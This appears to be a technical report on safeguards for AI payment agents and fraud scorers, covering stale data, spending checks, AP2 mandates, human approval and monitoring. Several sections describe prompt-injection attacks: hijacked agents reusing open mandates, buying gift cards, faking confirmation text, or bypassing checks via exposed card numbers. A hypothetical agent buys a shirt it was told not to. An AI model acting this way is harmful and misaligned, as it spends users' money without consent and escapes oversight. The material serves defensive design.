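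But zero can also be a real value, so a client who has never deposited a foreign cheque could give the model the same input as one whose records failed to load. The direction of the error is also hard to predict. Zeros may hide a record of suspicious deposits, or they may make an established client look new, and ChequeMark's designers associate new clients with higher risk.

Xu and colleagues also tested the system on clients with less history. When they raised the share of accounts under 18 months old from 5.6% to 20.7%, the system caught 80 of 88 frauds, compared with 83 of 88 in the original test. Those clients had short histories rather than missing ones, and all the data were synthetic, so the test doesn't show how well the system scores an established client whose records are missing. A safer design would give the model a separate signal for "unknown" and include examples with missing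 histories in its training data.

When ChequeMark's cache, a fast temporary copy of client data, is unavailable, the system reads the same data from the main database. This is better than substituting an invented value. It adds one or two seconds, which fits within the system's ten-second response limit.

Carrying the last value forward avoids the false zero, but the value may be too old. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, derived a condition under which this method is bound to fail. Let L be the time an event takes to reach the software that calculates a signal, W the interval between calculations, and d the delay in reading the result. The value is L + d old immediately after a calculation and up to L + W + d old just before the next one.

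One signal in Rajula's simulation, which tracks changes in location over ten minutes, had an L of 15 seconds and a W of 10. Ignoring the small reading delay, its value was always between 15 and 25 seconds old. If a decision can tolerate data up to 20 seconds old, the system can use the current value about half the time and carry the last acceptable one forward in between. If the decision can tolerate only 12 seconds, no value is ever acceptable, and the system has nothing recent to carry forward. The minimum workable age limit, as a share of the worst-case age, is

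(L + d)/(L + W + d),

which here is about 15/25, or 60%.

Rajula simulated 234,000 decisions using five such signals and compared each with the decision that perfectly current data would have produced. The minimum limits for the five signals ranged from 50% to 60% of their worst-case ages. With the limit at 50% or below, the system rejected every signal every time, and 92% of its decisions were wrong. At 51% the error rate was 10.3%, and from 52% upwards it was 0.4%. A slightly too strict limit caused so many errors because the system discarded data that were seconds old and relied on something older.

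Waiting for fresh data kept the error rate at or below 2.4%, but with the strictest limits it added several seconds to each request, far more than the 300 milliseconds in Trustly's example. Waiting would suit a bank that can briefly hold a transfer.

Heavy traffic can cause the same collapse. Rajula kept an age limit that gave 0.4% errors under light load and increased the rate of updates. When updates exceeded the 20 per second the system could process, the error rate rose to 92%. A surge like Trustly's on game weekends could therefore slow the model and make its data stale at the same time.

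Rajula repeated the experiment with real streaming and database software. The threshold appeared in the same place, but the collapse was milder. With the limit at 45% of the worst-case age, 35% of decisions were wrong. At 50%, 1.5% were wrong, and at 55%, none were. An early version of this system recalculated a signal only when a new event arrived, so the value for a quiet account kept ageing. A company should therefore recalculate signals on a timer and measure the age of its data in the running system.

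These experiments used a fixed decision rule and synthetic events, so the error rates do not predict how a trained fraud model would perform. The minimum age limit is more widely useful because a company can calculate it from its own delays before launch.

Rajula also tried shrinking old values gradually towards zero, which did slightly worse than leaving them unchanged. The signals were counts of recent events, so shrinking them hid real activity, and filling a gap with zero hides all of it.

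When a data feed fails, how quickly a signal changes should decide whether the company reuses the last known value or switches to a fallback model trained without that signal. The company can reuse an account's opening date indefinitely, and a customer's usual spending for perhaps a few days. The number of cards tried in the past ten minutes is out of date almost at once, so the fallback model is a better choice. It also helps to record which data were missing from each score, so that the company can score the payment again when the feed recovers if the shop has not yet shipped the goods.

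## Fixed spending limits on payment agents

A spending check is fixed code between a payment agent and its payment tool. It checks every request against a written policy, which limits how much money the agent can lose if it keeps running but orders the wrong thing. That is a greater danger than the agent stopping, because most purchases can wait. A payment agent therefore seldom needs a backup, whereas a fraud scorer that fails must be replaced by another model or a set of rules within milliseconds.

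### How the check works

The agent sends the check a request that names a payee and an amount. The check finds the policy for that agent and tests the request against each rule. If the request passes every rule, the check forwards it to the payment tool, which holds the card details or bank credentials. Otherwise, the check refuses the request and gives a reason, such as "over the daily total", so that the agent can change the order or ask its user. The check records either decision.

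An attacker cannot persuade fixed code to make an exception to a spending limit, but the code can enforce the limit correctly only if it has the right facts about the payment. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment service that takes these facts from the shop's authenticated checkout and ignores anything supplied alongside it. If a signed $200 checkout arrives with a separate statement that the price is $1, the service rejects the payment. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a design for agents that pay with cryptocurrency, applies the same principle when signing a payment. The software reads the recipient and the amount from the data it is about to sign, and sends the request to a person if it cannot read them. This also catches honest mistakes. Mao and colleagues point out that an agent can reason correctly about a purchase and then convert units incorrectly.

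Nothing should be able to change a payment request after it passes the check. Mao and colleagues describe attacks in which a compromised tool alters a payment after the agent makes a sound decision. In TrustBound, the agent receives only the identifier of an approved payment command. The agent can ask the service to carry out the command but cannot edit the amount.

### An example policy

Suppose a small company lets an agent buy office supplies under this policy.

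| Rule | Setting | Where the check gets the value |
|---|---|---|
| Payees | Northgate Paper, Hill Street Electronics | Payee's account in the payment request |
| Limit per payment | $300 | Amount in the payment request |
| Daily total | $500 in any 24 hours | The check's own record of payments |
| Merchant type | Office supplies, electronics | Shop's category code, from the payment provider |
| Hours | Monday to Friday, 8:00 to 18:00 | Server clock |
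| Expiry | 31 March | Server clock |
| Duplicate key | One payment per order number | Order number in the shop's checkout |

On a Tuesday in February, the agent has already spent $150 when it makes three more requests.

| Time | Request | Result | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | $180 to Northgate Paper, order 1041 | Allowed | $330 |
| 10:01 | The same request again, because the reply got lost | No new payment; the check returns the first result | $330 |
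| 11:00 | $240 to Hill Street Electronics, order 77 | Refused, because the total would reach $570 | $330 |

The check has to look for the duplicate key before it tests the daily total. Otherwise it would add the repeated $180 to the $330, get $510, and return an over-budget error for a payment that had already succeeded. The agent might then look for a cheaper supplier and buy the same paper twice.

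The key must also come from the order. If the agent can generate a new key for each attempt, two payments for the same order will look like two purchases. A request that reuses a key with a different amount or payee should fail, since it is not a retry.

In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) built a small prototype that limited agents buying access to data to $10 per request and $100 per day. The limits reduced total spending across the test scenarios from $550 to $400. A retry with the same key returned the original result, and the prototype refused a different key for a purchase already settled. It also blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a spent access token. The payments were simulated and everything ran on one server, so the tests show that the logic works but provide little evidence of how it would perform in a busy payment system.

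### Many payments under the limit

A limit on single payments does not restrict how many payments the agent makes. With a $100 limit and no other rule, an agent stuck in a loop can make 30 payments of $99 and spend $2,970. A daily limit of $500 stops it after five payments, at $495.

Even then, an error that nobody notices for 20 working days could cost $9,900. A policy that lasts for weeks therefore needs a total spending limit as well as a daily one. The expiry date also limits losses by ending a permission that its owner has forgotten.

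If the daily total resets at midnight, an agent that can buy at any hour can spend $495 just before midnight and another $495 just after. A rolling window, which adds up the previous 24 hours of spending at each request, prevents this.

Splitting a payment can also defeat approval rules. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) describes an attack in which someone makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination within 30 minutes. Each is below the $5,000 threshold at which a second person must approve, but together they move $24,000. A daily limit does not necessarily prevent this. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents a specification for agent permissions with example limits of $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per day, and all five transfers would fit within both.

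A better approval rule would add up recent payments to the same payee. The second transfer would then bring the total to $9,600, and the check would hold that transfer for approval.

### Simultaneous requests

Agents can send several requests at once, and some split their work among sub-agents that share a budget. Suppose a policy allows single payments of up to $300, and two sub-agents, A and B, each request $300 from a $500 budget at nearly the same time.

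| Step | Check without a reservation | Check with a reservation |
|---|---|---|
| A requests $300 | Reads $500 remaining and approves | Reads $500 remaining, reserves $300 and approves |
| B requests $300 before A's payment completes | Reads $500 remaining and approves | Reads $200 remaining and refuses |
| Money spent | $600 | $300 |

The check without a reservation updates the budget only when a payment completes. To prevent the overspend, it has to count payments still in progress. Let B be the budget, S the money already spent, R the money reserved for payments in progress and a the new amount. The check should approve only if

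S + R + a ≤ B,

and it must add a to R in the same indivisible step. If it compared first and reserved a moment later, another request could still slip in between. Most databases can combine the two actions into one transaction, which other requests have to wait for.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, measured this race condition in agents' spending on language models, where the arithmetic is the same as for payments. Sub-agents overspent in all 30 trials when they shared an unlocked budget, and in none when the counter was properly locked. The unlocked version failed whenever the combined cost of three sub-agents exceeded the cap, so a generous budget could hide the fault for a long time.

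Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, from 21 software projects. They came from public bug reports, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, releases a reservation only if the operation certainly never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement is available, the software counts the maximum amount as spent. A payment timeout should therefore not free the money, because the $300 may already have left the account, and an agent that got its budget back could spend it again.

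Because of this caution, the agent may have to stop while part of its budget is unused. The problem is worse when the price is unknown in advance, as with a service that charges by usage, because the check has to reserve the highest plausible amount. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the eventual cost of a model call.

Small arithmetic errors can defeat a spending limit. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, lets an agent hand part of its budget to another agent, but version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. If an agent with $500 handed over −$100, its own budget would rise to $600. That version also kept running after a dollar budget was exhausted. The next release fixed both faults. A spending check needs to reject negative amounts too, since a request for −$200 would make room for another $200 of purchases.

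The payment provider can enforce the reserved amount as a second barrier. In a design from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), each approved payment gets its own instrument with a spending limit, such as a single-use virtual card. A ledger lists the identifier, payee and limit of each one. The limits, including fees, may not add up to more than the budget. If a shop tries to charge $350 to a card with a $300 limit, the provider declines the charge, even though the spending check approved the purchase. A retry uses the same identifier, so the provider can recognise it as a duplicate.

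### What TrustBound proves

When a payment's outcome is unknown, the reservation protects the budget, but the company still needs to find out whether the money moved. TrustBound addresses this problem for a batch of payments.

The paper's example is a travel company whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment. No reply arrives, so the company pauses the agent. The payment may still be waiting at the provider or may already have gone through.

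The service records each payment in a journal before giving permission to carry it out. To close the batch, it raises a "fence" that blocks new entries and new permissions but leaves earlier permissions valid. It then waits until each earlier permission has either been used to make a payment or become permanently unusable. Finally, it obtains the true outcome of every payment in the journal.

Nandi and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, to prove what follows from these steps. After the fence, the journal cannot change, and it contains every outstanding permission and completed payment. Once no permissions are outstanding, no more payments can be completed. If the reports on every journal entry are true, the service can also determine exactly which payments were completed.

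In the hotel example, R becomes empty when the provider makes the payment, even if its reply gets lost. No further payment can happen, but the company cannot close its books until it has asked the provider whether the payment went through.

The proofs hold for any number of payments, but they do not include amounts of money. A service could satisfy every proven property and still spend $600 from a $500 budget. The proofs also do not cover the two features that matter most for spending limits, checkout-bound facts and reserved allowances.

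| Part of TrustBound | Status |
|---|---|
| After the fence, the journal covers every past or possible payment | Proved |
| With no permissions outstanding, no further payment can happen | Proved |
| True reports identify exactly which payments happened | Proved |
| Every payment route goes through the service, and agents cannot reach its keys | Assumed |
| The provider reports truthfully, and a cancelled payment stays cancelled | Assumed |
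| The working software follows the proved model | Checked on six recorded histories |
| The service takes payment facts only from the checkout | Tested |
| A task must claim its allowance before work starts | Tested |
| Refunds, partial payments and money totals | Outside the proved model |

The allowances work like the reservations described above. If a task claims $300 of a $500 travel budget and the company then cancels the task, the $300 stays reserved, because some of it may already be spent. An allowance that no task has claimed becomes available again. The software cannot automatically recover claimed money that turns out to be unspent.

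Nandi and colleagues tested the service against a simulated payment provider. They ran 864 cases with different orders of events, lost replies and restarts. The service resolved 768 and correctly left the other 96 open because a permission was still outstanding. In 40 further cases, scripted clients retried, replayed and forged requests without causing a second charge.

Tests with several workers running at once exposed a fault. One worker read a payment's status as unfinished and paused. A second worker recorded the payment as complete. The first then resumed and made its update using the old status. The service treated the two reports as a conflict and could not close the batch. As in the budget race, a worker had acted on an outdated value. Holding a lock across both the read and the update fixed the fault.

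No test involved real money. An earlier prototype made nine requests in Stripe's test mode, but the client program could read the service's payment key, which breaks one of the assumptions behind the proofs.

### Published designs compared

Uchibeke's specification, the Open Agent Passport, is the most thoroughly measured of the general-purpose designs. A "passport" is a signed file that lists an agent's permitted actions and limits. Before the agent uses any tool, a hook in the surrounding software sends the request to a rule engine, which allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. If the engine is unavailable, the request is denied by default.

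Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the system, timed 1,000 requests in each of several configurations. The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, and 99% took no more than 77, excluding network travel time. Comparing the request with the rules took about 15 milliseconds, and looking up the passport and signing the decision took most of the rest. Running the check locally took longer, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because it started a separate Python process. Either delay is acceptable for an agent because it has no checkout deadline.

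Version 1.0 checks each request separately, so it does not detect split payments. The example passport includes a daily cap, but enforcing it requires a running total, and the rules may not use outside records. A draft of version 1.1 adds running totals. The specification includes an option to refer requests to a person, but the software does not yet. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents a rival system, the passport identifies the agent but not the user behind each message. Someone who gained access to the agent's chat could therefore request any payment within its limits. *APort Vault* (2026) tested the same architecture against human-written attacks on 14 models.

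*Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) presents a protective layer for the standard x402 payment software. The layer limits each payment, the rolling 24-hour total and spending at each website, and it blocks repeated payment requests. Stantchev's measurements cover a feature that removes personal data from payment messages, not the spending limits. On 2,000 synthetic messages, that feature had an F1 score of 0.898, and 99% of checks took no more than 5.73 milliseconds.

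In this layer, several copies of the software can check for duplicate payments against a shared record of past requests. If that record times out, each copy falls back on its own memory, and two copies might then each accept the same payment once.

*FST Pay* (Burhan, Quadri and Sultana, 2026) specifies six fixed rules in a design for teenagers' payments in India. The system blocks a payment if it exceeds the hard limit, goes to a prohibited type of merchant such as a casino, falls outside permitted hours or comes from a tampered device. It sends a payment to a parent for review if the payee is unfamiliar, the amount is fairly large or the payment would push the rolling total over its limit. It allows all other payments. A review step would suit payment agents too, since an unusual purchase may be legitimate. The rolling total counts past spending, so the design would also need to reserve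 amounts for pending payments to handle simultaneous requests. Burhan and colleagues have not tested the system, and its response time of under 15 milliseconds is a target.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file format for such rules. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, a resource and a condition, and whether to allow, deny or escalate the request. An exception must include its approver and an end date. A validator catches faults such as a policy that expires before it starts. The card is meant to accompany the agent and guide its behaviour, but an agent under attack may ignore guidance, so the card is a guardrail only when separate software enforces it.

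| Design | Running total | Measured | Specified or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agent Passport 1.0 | No | Decision time and resistance to attacks | Referral to a person |
| Hardened x402 client | Rolling 24 hours | Removal of personal data | Effect of the spending limits |
| FST Pay | Rolling window | Nothing | All six rules and the response time |
| Policy Cards | Depends on the enforcing software | Nothing | Enforcement during payments |
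| APEX | Current day | Spending, replays and delay, with simulated payments | Simultaneous requests |
| AESP | Budget counters and reservations | Nothing beyond software tests | Share of bad payments blocked, and delay |

### Where fixed limits fail

The check enforces whatever policy it receives. If someone types a daily total of $5,000 instead of $500, the file is still valid and the agent can spend ten times as much as intended. Mao and colleagues note that a policy can also be too strict, which stops the agent from doing its job. They favour permissions for one narrow task over standing access to an account. A company can test a new policy against several months of past purchases and count how many legitimate ones it would have refused.

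The check doesn't limit spending if the agent can reach the money another way. For example, if a developer leaves the company's card number in a file the agent can read, the agent can enter it on a shop's checkout page without going through the check. Mao and colleagues consider checking an agent's proposed actions the most robust single defence, but add that the checking layer needs protection against bypass. In AESP, the signing software accepts requests only through the policy engine, and Wang states that the guarantee no longer holds if an agent can reach the signing functions directly.

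Such a bypass may not show up in the check's own records. Nandi and colleagues simulated two runs that differed by one payment made outside the service. The service's readings of the payments it knew about were the same in both runs, but the provider had collected 200 cents in one and 300 in the other. A company should therefore compare its records with the full account statement, which includes payments the service never handled.

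An approved payee can also receive a payment for the wrong purpose. Hill Street Electronics, in the example policy, may sell gift cards. If a prompt injection makes the agent buy a $150 gift card for a stranger, the payee, amount, merchant type and hours are all acceptable, and the order number is new. In *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments*, a survey of payment systems for agents, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) call this misuse under valid authorisation and point out that the permission remains in force until someone revokes it. A rule about which items the agent may buy could block the gift card if the checkout lists the basket's contents in machine-readable form. The list of permitted items can come from a mandate, the user's signed record of what the agent may buy.

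Zhang and colleagues also argue that rules for individual transactions miss sequences that exceed the intended budget through repetition, splitting or timing. Mao and colleagues similarly conclude, from incidents and constructed scenarios, that the most damaging campaigns are often cumulative. Direct evidence is limited. For payments split to avoid money-laundering thresholds, Mao and colleagues list only one work with a confirmed incident, a working demonstration or an experiment. Neither survey measures how often such sequences occur or how many a cap on the running total would stop.

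Several agents can also split a series of payments among themselves while each stays within its own policy. Ten agents with a daily limit of $500 each can spend $5,000 a day from the same account. The company can prevent this by adding a limit for the whole account and having the check reserve each payment amount against both limits in one indivisible step.

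## Signed permission and human approval

A spending check protects the company that runs it, but the shop and the bank that receive an agent's payment request cannot see the check's policy. The request alone does not prove that the customer agreed to the payment. A *mandate*, the customer's signed record of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay, can supply that proof. The cryptographic signature shows whose key approved the record and stops matching if anyone alters it.

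Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for mandates, in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases that the agent completes while the user is away. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, are continuing to develop AP2. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment to study, so they built their own test system for *Beyond the Mandate*. There is therefore little evidence of how AP2 performs with real purchases.

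### Five roles and two mandates

The main specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles.

| Role | What it does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the basket and completes the purchase | An AI assistant |
| Merchant | Supplies the basket and checks that the user approved the items | A ticket shop |
| Credential provider | Checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token | A digital wallet |
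| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the token belongs to this basket and processes the payment | The shop's card processor |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are approving and obtains their consent | A confirmation screen on a phone |

One company can play several roles. The trusted surface must not use a language model to communicate, the shopping agent normally does, and the other three roles may. Every mandate check must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. A shop can let a chatbot put together a basket, but the chatbot must not decide whether the mandate is valid. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires this because it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

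The *checkout mandate* shows the merchant that the user approved the items. The *payment mandate* shows the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network that the user approved the payment. Because the mandates are separate, the payment companies do not need to see the basket.

A hash, a short code calculated from a file, links the mandates. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The merchant signs the basket, and both mandates contain the hash of the signed basket. If a thief attaches a stolen payment mandate to another basket, the hashes differ and the payment fails. AP2 also requires some randomness in the signed basket. Otherwise, a payment company could work out what the user bought by hashing likely baskets until one matched.

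### When the user approves the final basket

Suppose a user asks an agent for two concert tickets for under $200 in total and stays to approve the purchase. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps:

1. The agent fills a basket with two tickets for $190, and the shop signs it.
2. The agent gets the user's payment options from the credential provider and picks a card.
3. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
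4. The trusted surface shows them to the user, who confirms with a fingerprint, for example. It then signs both mandates.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the current basket.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment. The processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

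If the basket costs $240, the user can refuse it at step 4, and the credential provider will not release a token without a signed mandate. No software enforces the $200 limit here, which exists only in the user's conversation with the agent, so a user who taps "confirm" without reading has validly approved $240. If the price rises from $190 to $240 after the user has approved it, the shop must reject the purchase at step 6, because the hash of the new basket does not match the mandate.

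Signed permission protects the user only if the user sees what the trusted surface signs. In one of AP2's examples, the agent's request contains the text for the confirmation screen and the mandates as separate objects. An agent under attack could put $150 in the text and $240 in the mandates. The trusted surface should therefore build its screen from the mandates, or refuse to sign when the two differ.

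Since the user is present anyway, a simpler option is for the agent to fill the basket and let the user pay on the shop's ordinary checkout page.

### When the agent buys alone

If the tickets go on sale at 3 a.m., the user can sign two *open* mandates before going to bed. These contain constraints instead of a final basket, and both include the agent's public key so that only that agent can use them. When the tickets appear, the agent fills a basket and signs two *closed* mandates, which apply only to that basket. The shop and the credential provider each receive the relevant open and closed mandates and check that the purchase satisfies the user's constraints.

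The shop has no basis for rejecting a $240 basket on price because AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two constraints, one for permitted merchants and one for permitted items. The price cap belongs in the payment mandate, so the credential provider rejects the basket before releasing a token, and the shop never receives anything it can charge.

The agent might also enter $190 in the payment mandate for a basket that costs $240. The credential provider sees the hash but not the prices, so it would approve the $190. The shop's processor has to check that the token is right for this checkout, and it should notice the $50 difference.

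| What happens | Who should reject the purchase | When |
|---|---|---|
| User present; the basket costs $240 | User | Before signing |
| User present; the price rises to $240 after approval | Merchant | On comparing the basket with the mandate |
| User away; the payment mandate is for $240 | Credential provider | Before releasing a token |
| User away; the payment mandate is for $190 but the basket costs $240 | Merchant payment processor | Before taking the payment |

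Developers need to be careful with units. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the price cap in cents, so "under $200" is a maximum of 19999, but a short example on the same page has a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A credential provider that mistook cents for dollars would read the user's cap as $19,999.

The constraint on items requires the basket to contain only the listed items in the listed quantities. A spending check may miss a gift card added by a prompt injection, but under this constraint the shop has to reject the basket even if the total is under $200.

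But the constraint works with product identifiers, and people rarely think in those terms. One of AP2's examples is a request for two tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Version 0.2 has no constraint for closeness to a stage, so the agent would have to translate the request into a list of acceptable tickets. Developers can define new constraints, but under a fail-closed rule in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a shop or credential provider must treat any constraint it does not recognise as failed. The resulting error can bring the user back to approve the final basket, but a user who is asleep may lose the tickets.

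### Using an open mandate twice

Suppose a prompt injection takes over the agent after the user has signed open mandates for one pair of tickets. The agent buys a pair for $190. It then fills another basket with a second pair and signs new closed mandates under the same open ones. Each basket satisfies every constraint, but the user has now paid $380. The agent could continue until the mandates expire or the shop sells out.

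AP2 forbids this, but the rule applies to the shopping agent, which may not present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection of its previous attempt. This keeps an honest agent from paying twice when a reply gets lost, but an agent under an attacker's control will ignore the rule. The security guidance in AP2's documentation assigns the duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is the language model. Credential providers, networks and processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates but are not required to.

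The pages on the individual mandates partly address this gap. The payment mandate has two constraints for repeated purchases. *Agent recurrence* limits how often the agent can buy, and *budget* limits the total. The credential provider must evaluate every constraint in the mandate, and both of these require a record of earlier purchases, so it has to keep one for any mandate that includes them. A mandate for a single purchase would normally include neither, so it has less protection against reuse than one for a monthly order. The checkout mandate has no equivalent constraint, so a shop does not have to check whether it has seen the same open mandate before.

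A user's software could work around this by adding a $200 budget and a recurrence limit of one to every one-off mandate. The budget is more reliable because AP2's wording is unclear about whether the recurrence count includes the purchase under review. If it does not, a limit of one would allow two purchases. The mandate should also name a single card, since two credential providers would keep separate totals.

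A better solution is for the credential provider to record every open mandate it accepts and refuse a second purchase under the same mandate unless the mandate allows repeats. The provider would have to look up the mandate and record its use in one indivisible step, as a spending check does when it reserves money.

The agent's developer can help by keeping the agent's signing key behind fixed code that checks each closed mandate before signing it, as AP2 suggests. But shops and credential providers cannot tell from a signature whether the developer has done this, so they still need to do their own check.

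*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) pointed out the same problem in an earlier version, which did not require verifiers to prevent a mandate from being used more than once. Aviv and colleagues include single use among the security requirements for version 0.2, and would let an open mandate authorise several purchases only if its recurrence and budget constraints allow it.

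### Valid purchases that are still wrong

*What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* (Umoh, October 2026) gives the example of an agent that could stay within its budget and still book a non-refundable flight for the wrong date. AP2's date constraint would not prevent this, because it restricts the payment date, not the flight date. The mandate would have to identify the right flight, but the agent drafts the mandate. If the user asks for 14 June and the agent enters the flight on 14 July, the user may sign without noticing. Every later check will then confirm that the agent bought what the user approved.

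Aviv and colleagues point out that a signature protects a mandate only once the mandate exists. Product listings, tool results and messages from other agents all influence what goes into it beforehand, so an attacker who manipulates them can obtain a valid signature for a purchase the user did not want.

Each company may also hold only part of the record of a purchase. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original request, convert it into limits that other companies can enforce, and have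 the user approve those limits.

AP2 would stop the shirt purchase if the shop required a mandate and the user had never signed one. It would not stop it if an open mandate from last week's shopping still allowed shirts. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent enough time for its task, and the open mandates in its worked example last one hour. It also advises shopping agents to let users manage their active mandates. That control is less dependable when the agent is compromised, unless the control runs in a separate part of the app.

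### When to ask the user

The usual safeguard against the problem in the flight example is to ask the user before paying. Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president and chief technology officer, told Umoh that part of the answer is "bringing humans back into the loop", so that they can refuse even if the agent misbehaves. Under AP2, a shop that is unsure whether it can meet the user's request may require the user to confirm. The card's issuer, the credential provider or the shop can also challenge a payment with an existing identity check, which the user completes on a trusted surface.

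Each question takes some of the user's attention, however, and a user who sees too many may start approving them without reading. Let q be the chance that a purchase is wrong, r the chance that the user notices, L the loss if the purchase goes through, and c the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when

qrL > c.

Suppose 1% of an agent's purchases are wrong, an attentive user notices 80% of the mistakes, and each interruption takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time. Asking for approval saves an average of $3.20 on a $400 non-refundable flight, which justifies the interruption, but only 12 cents on a $15 household item, which does not. If the user can cancel the flight for a $20 fee, the loss from a mistake falls to $20 and asking saves only 16 cents.

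Suppose the agent buys 60 household items and two such flights in a month. If it asks only about the flights, the questions cost $1 and prevent $6.40 of losses on average. If it asks about everything, the user might become careless and notice only 10% of the mistakes. The questions would then cost $31 and prevent $1.70 of losses, and the losses prevented on the flights would fall from $6.40 to 80 cents.

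These figures are assumptions that a company could replace with its own. It can measure r by occasionally showing consenting users a wrong basket in a test and counting how many approve it. The share of requests that users approve is less informative, because a high share could mean either that the agent is accurate or that users aren't reading the requests.

An agent should therefore ask the user to approve purchases that are expensive, hard to reverse or unusual for that user, and rely on fixed limits for the rest. Fixed code has to decide when approval is needed, because a manipulated agent would not ask. The confirmation screen should show the details most likely to be wrong, which for a flight are the date, the route and the refund terms. The signed basket in AP2's shoe example includes the shop's return policy, so a trusted surface could warn the user when a purchase can't be returned.

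Most people may prefer to approve an agent's purchases for now. In 2026, Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* reported that only one consumer in ten would let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. The figure measures stated willingness, which may change as people get used to agents. *Agentic Payments*, research by the British bank NatWest, likewise found that customers want reassurance as well as convenience.

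### What Mastercard and Visa offer

Mastercard's Agent Pay handles purchases by consumers' agents, such as an assistant that watches the price of concert seats and buys them within a set budget. A separate service, Agent Pay for Machines, lets automated systems pay one another within defined limits. According to McLaughlin, control depends on knowing which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy.

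Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is meant to secure communication between the agent and the shop during a transaction, according to FStech's *Banks, bots and buying*. With secure communication, a shop can verify that a message came from a particular agent and that nobody changed it on the way. The shop would still need evidence of the user's permission, such as a mandate, because a genuine agent can pass on a mistaken or manipulated order that the user did not want.

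Both networks' cards may eventually use common rules. On 1 September 2026, EMVCo (2026), the technical body that manages the EMV specifications for card payments, published a draft framework for payments by agents and invited comments until the end of the month. It covers how to establish that a consumer authorized an agent to buy, particularly when the consumer's intent has to last over time. AP2's open mandates address the same problem. The framework may lead to a specification, but shops cannot yet rely on it to check an agent's permission.

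### The banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, six banks warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of private data. The banks were NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank. Their report said the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Customers were enthusiastic about agents but worried about wrong purchases, overspending and fraud, and did not know who would help them if something went wrong.

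The banks described two risks that a mandate cannot remove on its own. An agent may ask for a customer's card details and type them directly into a website, and the shop then sees an ordinary card payment. An agent may also steer the customer towards a payment method with weaker protection. A mandate can restrict the payment method, but only if the user or their software includes that constraint.

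The banks want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction, explain more clearly how agents make decisions, and protect customers' data. They also want customers and merchants to be free to choose among services that work together. Disclosure would be especially useful because an issuer that knows an agent is buying can ask for a mandate or send the customer a confirmation request. The banks also have a commercial interest. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* quotes an argument that banks must bring language models into their own services or lose customers to ChatGPT.

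Some agents already work without any such permission system. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents in customers' accounts. Later that month, Bank of America told customers to stop giving agents their banking passwords (Collins, 2026, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*). A password carries no price cap, list of permitted shops or expiry date. An agent that logs in with one may be able to send an instant transfer, and unless the bank asks for further confirmation, the customer may learn of the payment only after it is final.

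## Detecting misbehaviour and stopping payments

Spending limits and mandates restrict payment agents, but an agent can still make many bad payments within them, and they don't apply to fraud scorers. A company therefore also has to detect when an agent or fraud scorer misbehaves and stop it while the losses are still small.

### Signals from fastest to slowest

The delays in the table are typical for a busy processor. A small merchant needs longer to collect enough payments to judge.

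| Signal | Usual delay | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and response times | Seconds | A scorer that is down or slow | Wrong scores that arrive on time |
| Payment value per minute | About a minute | An agent stuck in a loop | Small or infrequent wrong payments |
| Approval rate | Minutes | A scorer that suddenly blocks or passes too much | Errors that cancel out across customers |
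| Score distribution | Minutes to hours | Missing data or a new kind of traffic | Fraud that resembles ordinary payments |
| Customer complaints | Minutes to weeks | Wrong items, wrong payees and duplicates | Losses that customers have not noticed |
| Chargebacks | Weeks to months | Frauds that the scorer passed | Good payments that the scorer declined |

The fast signals show that something has changed, but usually not whether the payments were fraudulent. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time before this is known the "blind period". Customers typically report unauthorised charges days or weeks later, and payment companies often wait 120 days or more before judging a fraud model's results.

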